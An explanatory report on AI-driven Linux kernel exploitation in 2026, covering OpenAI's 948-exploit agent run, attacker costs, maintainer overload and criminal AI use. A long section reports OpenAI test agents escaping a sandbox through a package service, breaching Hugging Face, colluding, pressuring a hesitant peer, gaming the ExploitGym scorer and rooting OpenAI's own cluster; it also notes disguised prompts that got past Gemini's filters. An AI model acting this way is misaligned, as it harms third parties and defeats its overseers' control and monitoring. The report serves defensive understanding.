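Specialists steered the searches that led to Copy Fail and PwnEscape, and each search found only a few serious flaws. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI searched the Linux kernel on a far larger scale, and agents did nearly all the work, from choosing the code to drafting the patches. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports that the run produced root exploits for 948 flaws and cost $1.2 million.

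### From 40 million lines of code to 948 exploits

Linux has more than 40 million lines of code, so a first group of agents, the scouts, chose which parts to examine. They looked for code that matters for security and that a user with few rights can reach. According to *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026), they picked 5,034 places totaling 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel.

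Analyst agents then read the chosen code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours, far more than people could check by hand. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, quotes OpenAI's view that the difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to working out which were real, what an attacker could do with them, and which ones the maintainers should hear about first.

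Triage agents did the first part of that work. For each possible flaw, they wrote a test program and ran it in a virtual machine with tools that detect memory errors. They reproduced 1,724 of the flaws within 30 hours. Some of the other 584 were also real, but the agents lacked the time or the right conditions to trigger them. So at least three in four of the analysts' reports were correct, compared with about one in 50 in Heelan's 2025 test of o3, which had no tools.

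A reproduced flaw may only crash the machine. Exploit agents therefore tested whether an ordinary user could gain anything from it and, if so, wrote a program to prove it. Some flaws let the user read kernel memory, and others gave them root access. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that were new to them and to the outside experts they consulted.

Agents also drafted a patch for each flaw. OpenAI's security researchers reviewed the exploit, the patch and the proposed severity rating before reporting a flaw to the kernel's maintainers.

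| Stage | Result | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Scouts choose code | 5,034 places to examine | about 7% of the kernel's code |
| Analysts look for flaws | 2,308 possible flaws | about one for every two places |
| Triage agents test them | 1,724 reproduced flaws | 75% |
| Exploit agents seek root | 948 flaws with a root exploit | 55% |
| Exploit agents seek leaks | 291 flaws that leak information | 17% |

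The last two rows both start from the 1,724 reproduced flaws. If no flaw appears in both rows, 485 of those flaws gave an attacker neither root nor a leak.

According to OpenAI's statement, reproducing the flaws took 30 hours. The headline of The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) suggests that the 30 hours also covered the exploits. Antipov says the whole study lasted ten days.

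### How OpenAI counted

The exploit agents wrote 1,169 root exploits. Some used the same flaw, so OpenAI grouped them and counted 948 distinct flaws. The number of flaws is more meaningful than the number of exploits because one patch should stop every exploit that depends on the same flaw.

The grouping also affects the 55% in the table. The 1,724 reproduced flaws may contain repeats too, in which case the share that led to root was higher. Before grouping, there were 68 root exploits for every 100 reproduced flaws.

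In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. ExploitGym's agents had done the same. If a report describes one flaw and the exploit uses another, the maintainer may fix the first and wrongly believe that the exploit no longer works. OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit used the intended flaw.

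### What the exploits were tested on

The target machines ran the latest kernel and the standard desktop version of what OpenAI calls "a commonly used Linux distribution", with its normal protections on. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) names two of these protections, address randomization and SMEP. SMEP is a processor feature that stops the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory. Attackers once relied on putting their own code in that memory, which they controlled, and tricking the kernel into running it.

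In ExploitGym, the best agent in May exploited about 4% of the kernel flaws with the defences on. OpenAI's 55% is much higher, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's scouts looked only at code that an ordinary user can reach, so the flaws they led to were more promising from the start than those on ExploitGym's fixed list.

Not all of the 948 exploits would work on every Linux machine, because distributions and kernel versions differ. OpenAI tested on the latest kernel, where nobody had yet fixed these flaws. But some of the flaws may be recent and absent from the older kernels that many machines run.

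All 948 are local exploits, and OpenAI ran them from an ordinary user's account. An agent in a sandbox usually has less access to the kernel than such a user, so the run doesn't show that all 948 could break out of a container, though an attacker needs only one that can.

### What an attacker would pay

The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, which pay for the use of OpenAI's models, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 exploited flaws. Unlike the prices Anthropic gave in April for two selected exploits, this average includes the cost of all failed attempts. It doesn't include the wages of the people who built the system and reviewed its results.

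An attacker can stop after the first exploit that works. The run cost about $240 for each place the scouts picked, and about one place in five led to a root exploit for a new flaw. Suppose the flaws were spread evenly and the attacker finished with each place before starting on the next. The attacker would then have roughly a two in three chance of finding a root exploit after spending $1,280, and roughly a 97% chance after spending $4,000.

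The real cost could be lower, because an attacker can start with the most promising code and doesn't need to pay for patches. It could also be higher, because flaws cluster in some parts of the kernel and an attacker might start with others. Either way, the attacker would spend thousands of dollars rather than $1.2 million.

An attacker needs more than money. As far as is known, only OpenAI and its partners had access in October to the model that OpenAI used, and a weaker model would have to search longer. The attacker also needs a victim whose kernel still contains the flaw, and a way to run a program on that machine.

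Building the system around the model, with its scouts, analysts and test machines, used to be a serious obstacle, but models now help with this too. OpenAI's *patch the planet* describes how engineers at Trail of Bits had GPT-5.5-Cyber set up a software testing lab with limited guidance. The setup took less than a day, and the engineers estimated that doing it by hand would ordinarily take at least several weeks.

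OpenAI also compared its costs with the prizes that the contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPwn have paid for similar exploits. Antipov reports that 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million at those rates, or roughly $20,000 to $70,000 each. The prize for a single exploit is a fair indication of what one used to cost, but the total is much less informative because nobody would pay full price for hundreds of them. TyphoonPwn paid for only three in May before closing the category.

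### Weaker models

In June, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced 24 root exploits for Linux. The October run produced about 40 times as many, but OpenAI had since built a much larger system around the newer model, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more capable that model is.

Fikar reports in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* that the new model found about five times as many root flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol had found in July, which puts Sol's total at around 190. It did so even though maintainers had been patching the kernel in the meantime, which had probably removed some of the easier flaws.

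Reports disagree about which model OpenAI used. Fikar says it was GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Stegmüller, in *GPT-6 Cyber*, connects the result with the model of that name, which OpenAI introduced in November. GPT-6 Cyber is more likely, since OpenAI's report described the model as upcoming.

The difference between 190 flaws and 948 matters less to an attacker, who needs only one, than to the people who have to fix them. Pwn.ai had access to Sol by August, when it used the model in its work on PwnEscape. Some outsiders may therefore have been able to run a search like OpenAI's months before OpenAI published its results, if they could get past the filters against misuse.

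### How many flaws the maintainers had fixed

OpenAI's agents wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws, but a draft patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it. Some coverage gave the impression that the flaws were already fixed. Fadilpašić's (2026) article was titled *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, and Leong wrote that the experiment had "found and fixed" nearly 1,000.

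By the end of the ten-day study, according to Antipov, the maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws (about 6%) in the main Linux source code. Patches for another 43 were ready, and people were discussing 299 flaws in public. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 545 and 649 flaws had no patch and were not being discussed in public.

Other people may have found the 299 flaws independently, which would indicate how often separate searches find the same flaws. Or OpenAI may have reported them and developers were discussing them on public mailing lists, which is how Linux flaws are usually fixed. In either case, an attacker could read about nearly a third of the flaws, most of which still had no fix in the main source code.

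The Linux maintainers accepted 61 fixes in ten days, which would be fast for most software projects. OpenAI had sent them hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious, and describes them as "moving quickly". But they were already dealing with an unusual number of reports from elsewhere.

### The flood of reports

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, published a chart in August of how many catalogued vulnerabilities, or CVEs, each release had fixed. According to the Russian article *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 each, Linux 7.0 fixed more than 1,000, and Linux 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. A release comes out every nine or ten weeks, so the figure for 7.2 works out to more than 20 a day. Kroah-Hartman remarked drily that some random tools seemed to have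 become a little better at finding bugs in recent months.

Developers fixed these flaws, many of which had been in the kernel for years, so the rise doesn't mean that new versions are less secure. Linux developers also assign CVEs as a precaution, so a flaw can get one before anybody has shown that it is dangerous. OpenAI's 948 flaws are more serious because each comes with a working root exploit. One run found almost twice as many of them as the CVEs of all kinds that a typical release used to fix.

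Others have also used AI to find vulnerabilities. Intel's security staff confirmed several flaws that an AI-assisted analysis had found in the company's graphics driver. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including Linux. In September, maintainers called themselves "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

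Rushed fixes also create work for everyone who builds on the kernel. After Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, the developers issued several corrected versions of Linux 7.0 within days, partly because some of the first fixes were incomplete. Artem S. Tashkinov wrote in a complaint to them, quoted in Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*, that such releases cause "massive administrative fatigue" for maintainers and for the teams who pass the updates on to users.

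Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into it, was more hopeful in November. The second test version of Linux 7.4 was large, but partly because it included code Torvalds had been too busy to add to the first. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) relays a report that the worst may be over. It seems early to conclude that AI-prompted patches have peaked, because this was only days after OpenAI's announcement, when hundreds of the flaws OpenAI found still had no accepted fix.

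There is better evidence that AI has begun to reduce the maintainers' work as well as add to it. Torvalds credited AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. A report with a good patch takes a maintainer much less time than a report alone. The maintainer still has to read the patch, and a careless fix can introduce a new flaw, as when a security fix introduced CVE-2026-99312.

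### Reporting flaws in public

People who find serious flaws have traditionally reported them in secret to the maintainers, who then prepared a fix during an embargo, a period in which everyone involved kept quiet. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes new rules under which flaws found with AI go through the public process, with no embargo. The rules changed because many people are now finding the same flaws with AI, so secrecy mostly delays the fix.

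STAR Labs' intern and KyleBot both found the same flaw. The maintainers receive all the reports, so they can see better than anyone how often such overlaps happen. Keeping a flaw secret also prevents other developers from helping to fix it.

The new rules can also help attackers, who can learn from a public report where a flaw is before a patch exists. They can give the report to an agent, which then starts with nearly as much information as ExploitGym's agents had. The rules make sense if they shorten the time to a fix by more than they shorten the time to an attack, but they are too new for anyone to know whether they do.

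### Whether the search helps defenders

OpenAI argues in its title that such searches favour defenders, because each flaw that maintainers fix leaves attackers one fewer path to root. The company used a model that attackers didn't have and gave the results to the people who could fix the flaws. The Hacker News adds that finding and fixing flaws this way could eventually make attacks "cost prohibitive".

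The run's costs suggest that maintainers would have to fix more than 90% of the flaws before an attacker's average cost per exploited flaw reached the value of a contest prize. If an attacker repeated the whole search with an equally good model and found the same flaws except those already fixed, fixing 61 flaws would raise that average from $1,280 to about $1,370. Fixing 90% would raise it to about $12,800, and fixing 99% would raise it to about $128,000. A second search would also find some flaws that the first one missed, which would lower the average cost.

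OpenAI's new model still found five times as many root flaws as Sol, even after months of patching, so the number of flaws found depends heavily on the model. Defenders may fix nearly everything that today's models can find, then have to start again when a stronger one appears. They benefit from each stronger model if they can use it first and their fixes reach users before attackers catch up.

The second condition is harder to meet, because fixes reach users only through their distribution's updates. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, has shortened its cycle for such updates to two weeks because AI finds so many flaws. That is still much longer than the half day Claude Mythos Preview took to write one of its root exploits for a known flaw. The fix also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to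 find the mistake.

Owners also have to update products other than Linux. The Hacker News reports that Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities across all software in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and that the number Google considered high-risk rose from 131 to 350.

The search therefore helps defenders who update quickly much more than those who don't. A cloud company that installs kernel updates within days benefits from nearly every fix. A programmer who keeps postponing the restart that a kernel update usually requires is worse off for a while, because their laptop still has the flaws and attackers can now read about them.

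## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, three months before OpenAI set its agents to work on attacking the Linux kernel, agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. They escaped a sandbox, reached the internet and took data from the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users. Both companies have published long accounts, and outside researchers have examined part of the record, so this is the best documented case of its kind. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls it "the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it was still the most severe activity of this kind that the company had found from its models as of September.

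### A test with the safeguards off

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into exploits, on OpenAI's own computers. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, accounted for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, accounted for the rest. To measure the most these models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous requests and with few of its other safeguards.

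The sandbox gave the agents no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the only permitted connection was to an internal service for installing software packages. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service and reached the internet.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among them. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the result. Some agents had read online that ExploitGym counts only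 exploits of the intended flaw. But OpenAI's version didn't check for that, so the attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing, as OpenAI notes in its summary.

Greenblatt counts about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another when each should have been working alone. Not all of them took part in the attack. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined. A second agent hesitated for a similar reason, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

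### From the first connection to the disclosure

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet |
| 9 | Two agents separately gain root on the virtual machine around their sandbox |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in public |
| 11–13 | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
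| 19 | Agents use a known Linux flaw on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI detects suspicious activity there |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about credentials it had found among files its agents had stored, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

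The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process users' datasets, and gained root on at least one production machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's databases, internal messaging and cloud accounts. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of connected machines, in less than 13 hours.

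Hugging Face's users lost little, considering how much access the agents had. According to the company's technical timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. One agent proposed a change to a private code repository, but the change never became part of the product.

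The company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The agents were also rather careful. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, noted that whenever they sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a mode that only simulates the effect.

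Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and analyze the records, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready. That seems sensible, since the defenders faced refusals while the attacking agents ran with their filters off.

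### The part the kernel played

The two agents that gained root on 9 July had escaped from their container into the virtual machine around it. OpenAI doesn't say which flaw they used, and doesn't report that either agent reached the physical machine. When one of them tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it despite its root access, and it had to go through the package service instead. Other agents had reached the internet a day earlier. OpenAI's first disclosure had instead suggested that the models raised their privileges and moved from machine to machine until they found one with internet access.

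Ten days later, the agents used the Linux flaw CVE-2026-53362 on OpenAI's own systems. By then they could run code inside the package service, which ran in a container. They noticed that the machine's kernel had this recently published flaw, downloaded an exploit, adapted it to that machine and became root outside the container. They then moved to other systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

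The technical report states that the activity on OpenAI's systems, including the kernel exploit, contributed nothing to the Hugging Face breach, which had ended six days earlier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which follows a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, describes the exploit before the attack on Hugging Face, so readers could mistake it for a step in that attack.

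Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes a bug in the kernel's networking code that lets an ordinary user in a container become root on the host. Red Hat published the notice on 1 July and had released fixes for all its affected products by 14 July. To exploit the bug, an ordinary user needs user namespaces, which Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 allows by default. People often recommend user namespaces to make containers safer, but iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that using them "may actually worsen the situation".

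OpenAI's machine was therefore still vulnerable 18 days after the flaw became public. OpenAI doesn't name the machine's Linux distribution, so it isn't clear how long a patch had been available. A July advisory from the University of Wisconsin–Madison mentioned public exploit code and no reports of real attacks.

The agents' escape from OpenAI's cluster was technically close to the hardest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, but nobody had set up the cluster as a test or asked the agents to break out of it.

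On 27 August, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited and set a deadline of 30 August for fixing it, according to Knox Systems' *Knox CVE Database*. *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agency listed a flaw in the package service at the same time. Kovacs connects both flaws with OpenAI's agents, so the listing is not evidence that criminals had used either one. Release notes from JFrog, the maker of the package service, provide further confirmation. They credit OpenAI with eight flaws, according to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), though OpenAI's models found some of these in the review afterwards.

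### Missed warnings and new limits

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, during training, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. The staff on call traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package service had failed under the load from the agents, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

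OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It now has rules for who must act and who can stop a run. Software reads the models' written reasoning during training and tests, and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed what they were doing quite openly. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so this attack would be easier for them to catch than a new one.

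OpenAI also changed the sandboxes. Risky code must now run in a virtual machine with two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. High-risk work must not be able to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service, and OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment. It is also building tools that use its own models to attack these barriers regularly.

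The network changes probably matter most, since the agents got out through a service they had permission to use. A stronger sandbox around each agent would have done little about the flaws in that service. Network limits on a programmer's own computer raise the same question of whether a permitted service could give an agent a way out.

Outsiders have checked only some of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days and took no payment. They looked mostly at how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover the earlier warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or OpenAI's planned remedies. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it brought in, such as the security company CrowdStrike, for information about the kernel exploit and the new defences.

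### What a deliberate attacker could do with the same skill

The breach of Hugging Face itself is the part of the incident relevant to an attacker who runs their own agent. The escape is a better guide to what might happen if somebody took over an agent inside a company.

The attack on Hugging Face is in one respect stronger evidence than any of the laboratory tests, because the agents chose their own target, a live company whose staff were trying to keep intruders out. They found unknown flaws in its systems without the source code and combined them with stolen credentials, all without human help. A person would normally need several kinds of expertise and a lot of patience to do this.

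The agents also benefited from credentials and systems that other people had left exposed. The 14 user credentials were in a public dataset. Another credential, which gave the agents somewhere to store their files, came from a public archive of leaked text. They launched much of the attack from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents relied mainly on exposed credentials once they could run code, and that the attack's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. It therefore recommends the long-standing defenses of giving each account as few rights as possible and making credentials expire quickly.

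The research model carried out most of the attack, and no attacker could have obtained it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which is closer to what an attacker might get, reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data, but Hugging Face's systems blocked one agent's attempt to get wider access to a cluster. OpenAI has since found that its usual instructions and harness can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. That finding is reassuring about accidental breaches but is little evidence about deliberate attacks, because attackers would write their own instructions.

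OpenAI has not disclosed what the attack cost, saying only that the escape used "a substantial amount of inference compute". It was also running many agents at once for other reasons. A criminal would have to pay for every failed attempt, and a defender could notice thousands of failures. Hugging Face did notice the attack, but only after the agents had been active for most of a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

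The agents had credentials for databases, messaging and source code, and used them mainly to look for the answers to a test. An attacker who wanted money could have used the same access to copy far more customer data or demand a ransom. OpenAI expects deliberate attacks by groups of agents to be a near-term threat, and to be more sophisticated than this breach.

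## What attackers have done with AI, and which models they can get

Criminals have run groups of AI agents against real victims, though the public cases involve stolen passwords and patched flaws rather than kernels. Most of the evidence comes from two sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a series of reports on how attackers use AI, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts the vulnerabilities attackers exploited in the first half of the year. The table grades this evidence by how close it comes to the experiments with kernels and sandboxes.

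| What attackers did | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Used AI for other parts of an intrusion, such as researching victims or stealing passwords | Many cases, involving both criminals and states |
| Exploited flaws that other people had found with AI | 14 flaws by the end of June, at least one of them in the Linux kernel |
| Wrote exploits with AI | A criminal zero-day exploit in May, and automated attacks on patched flaws in November |
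| Wrote kernel exploits or sandbox escapes with AI | No public case found |

### Phishing, malware and stolen passwords

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI was helping attackers research victims, deceive people and write malware faster. The group's May report gave details. Attackers had asked models how the finance and security departments of large companies were organized, so they could write more convincing messages to staff with useful access. One attacker tried to work out the exact make and model of a particular person's computer, which often precedes an attack tailored to that machine. An Android program called PROMPTSPY sent a description of the victim's screen to Gemini, Google's AI model, and Gemini returned instructions on where to tap.

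By September, agents were running whole campaigns. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a group of agents to steal login details. According to IT Pro, the attacker first broke into an organization's cloud account and ran the agents there. They used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions. The six hours included planning the campaign and building the tools. OpenAI's agents also relied heavily on credentials inside Hugging Face, so a criminal with thousands of stolen credentials can do a lot of damage before needing a kernel exploit.

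### Flaws that AI found and attackers exploited

Attackers can also benefit from AI without using it. An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were within a week. Between them, the groups raised their privileges, stole data and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Greig doesn't say that any of them used AI.

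VulnCheck checked 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery against its records and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them. Those 14 include at least one flaw each in Microsoft Windows and the Linux kernel. VulnCheck doesn't say which kernel flaw was exploited, but Copy Fail is an obvious candidate because its exploit script was public.

The 14 flaws are 1.3% of the total, close to VulnCheck's 1.4% for vulnerabilities in general. CyberScoop used this comparison to report that attackers were no more likely to exploit AI-found flaws than others. The comparison is loose because VulnCheck's figure divides the flaws it newly listed as exploited over six months, whatever their age, by the number of flaws published in those months. About 30% of the exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. AI-found flaws are mostly recent, so a fairer comparison would leave out the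 old ones. Attackers might then appear somewhat more likely to exploit AI-found flaws than others, but with only 14 cases, any such difference could be chance.

VulnCheck also examined the 23,019 findings Anthropic had reported from Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. VulnCheck could trace 126 of them to published CVEs, one of which attackers had exploited. VulnCheck concluded that AI's impact so far had been "real but modest". That is a fair reading of the first half of 2026, but most of the findings were still secret, so attackers could not have learned of them from Anthropic. The low number of exploited flaws is therefore little evidence of what attackers could do with the same model. By October, according to The Hacker News, VulnCheck was calling AI-assisted discovery a "growing risk category" that lets people with little technical knowledge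 find flaws.

### Exploits that attackers wrote with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that it had identified, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker who had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing servers. Prominent criminals were planning to use it against many victims at once. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and thinks this may have stopped the attack.

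The flaw was a logic error. The program's developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second login step. Fuzzers tend to miss such errors because they don't cause crashes, but language models are good at noticing when two pieces of code contradict each other. Exploiting this flaw took far less work than gaining control of kernel memory, so the case is only weak evidence that criminals could write kernel exploits. However, some kernel flaws, including Copy Fail, are also logic errors.

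State-backed groups were also using AI to work on exploits. APT45, a group associated with North Korea, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google thinks managing exploits on that scale would be impractical without AI. A group with suspected links to China used two agent tools against a Japanese technology company, one to map its systems and the other to find weaknesses and test whether they were real.

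In September, Google's researchers thought attackers might be finding it easier to have AI compare patched and unpatched versions of a program than to search for new flaws. Google reported a case in November, in *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the framework did this with no human involved. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that this happened in real attacks and that both spies and criminals are increasingly adopting such frameworks.

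This is the most worrying public case for anyone slow to install updates, because agents that can do this unaided can attack many programs at once before fixes reach users.

### Why there may be no known kernel cases

We found no public case of an attacker using AI to write a kernel exploit or break out of a sandbox. The framework that Google described in November would qualify if any of the flaws it targeted were in a kernel, but *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes them only as "patched flaws". In the closest documented case, OpenAI's agents adapted a public exploit to gain root on the company's own systems, but they were not working for an attacker.

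CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities can't settle the question. A flaw can be listed without criminals having exploited it, as the Linux flaw from the OpenAI incident showed. A flaw's absence from the list is even weaker evidence that attackers haven't used it. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys, and in six months it saw attackers exploit 61 newly listed flaws on them, only 12 of which were on CISA's list.

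Even when investigators recover an exploit, they may be unable to tell whether AI wrote it. Google was highly confident that AI had been involved in the zero-day exploit because of the style of the script, which had long explanatory comments, neat help menus and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. An attacker can easily remove such clues, and kernel exploits are often compiled programs, which don't contain the programmer's comments. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, so it presumably had no record of the conversation to check. If an attacker runs the model on their own computer, no AI company has a record of the conversation.

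Kernel exploits are also easy to miss. An attacker typically uses one after getting a program to run on the machine, and a reliable exploit causes no crash. Decoys on the internet mostly attract attacks on services that anyone can reach, so they are less likely to catch a kernel exploit used later in an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group cautioned in its review of 2025 zero-day attacks that its count might be incomplete, and that people were still discovering past incidents.

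The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that no attacker has written a kernel exploit with AI. It is better evidence that criminals aren't using such exploits on a huge scale, because attacks on many thousands of machines are hard to hide for long.

Attackers may also have had little need to write kernel exploits. Someone who takes over an agent without a sandbox can already read the owner's files, and public exploits such as the Copy Fail script are free. Criminals who want money also have more direct targets. In a simulation by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 flaws in a set taken from real attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The simulated thefts came to $35 million. Attackers will have more reason to write kernel exploits as more people put their agents in sandboxes.

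### Why disclosures are not attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled between January and August 2026. A disclosure is a public notice that a flaw exists, often from someone who wants it fixed. An attack also requires a working exploit, a victim who hasn't installed the patch, and a way to reach their machine.

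More disclosures don't necessarily mean that software has become less secure. Epoch AI is almost certain that part of the recent increase happened because flaws became easier to find, but notes that more people may also be looking for them. A handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, account for many of this year's disclosures.

Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that became public and came under attack between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds per month. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, which must come from a different comparison.

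VulnCheck's count is broader, partly because it includes older flaws, and it grew more slowly. VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while published vulnerabilities rose 45%. The two counts differ on how fast attacks are increasing, but in both, far fewer flaws were exploited than disclosed.

Some evidence suggests that attackers have become faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first sign of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in the two previous years. Google attributes the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not to a surge in zero-days. For most people, installing updates promptly is therefore more useful than worrying about how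 many flaws are disclosed.

### Vetted access, filters and stolen accounts

AI companies offer their strongest cyber models, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to people they have vetted. Cheng and colleagues also describe Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is meant to let the company block suspicious requests more aggressively without cutting off people who are securing their own software.

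Everyone else gets models with filters. OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 in the ExploitGym test, but the researchers didn't try to disguise their requests the way real attackers do. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one group tell Gemini to act as an expert in the security of devices such as routers, then ask it to help check a router's software for flaws that an attacker could exploit without logging in. PROMPTSPY's request was worded as a geometry problem about the position of buttons on a screen.

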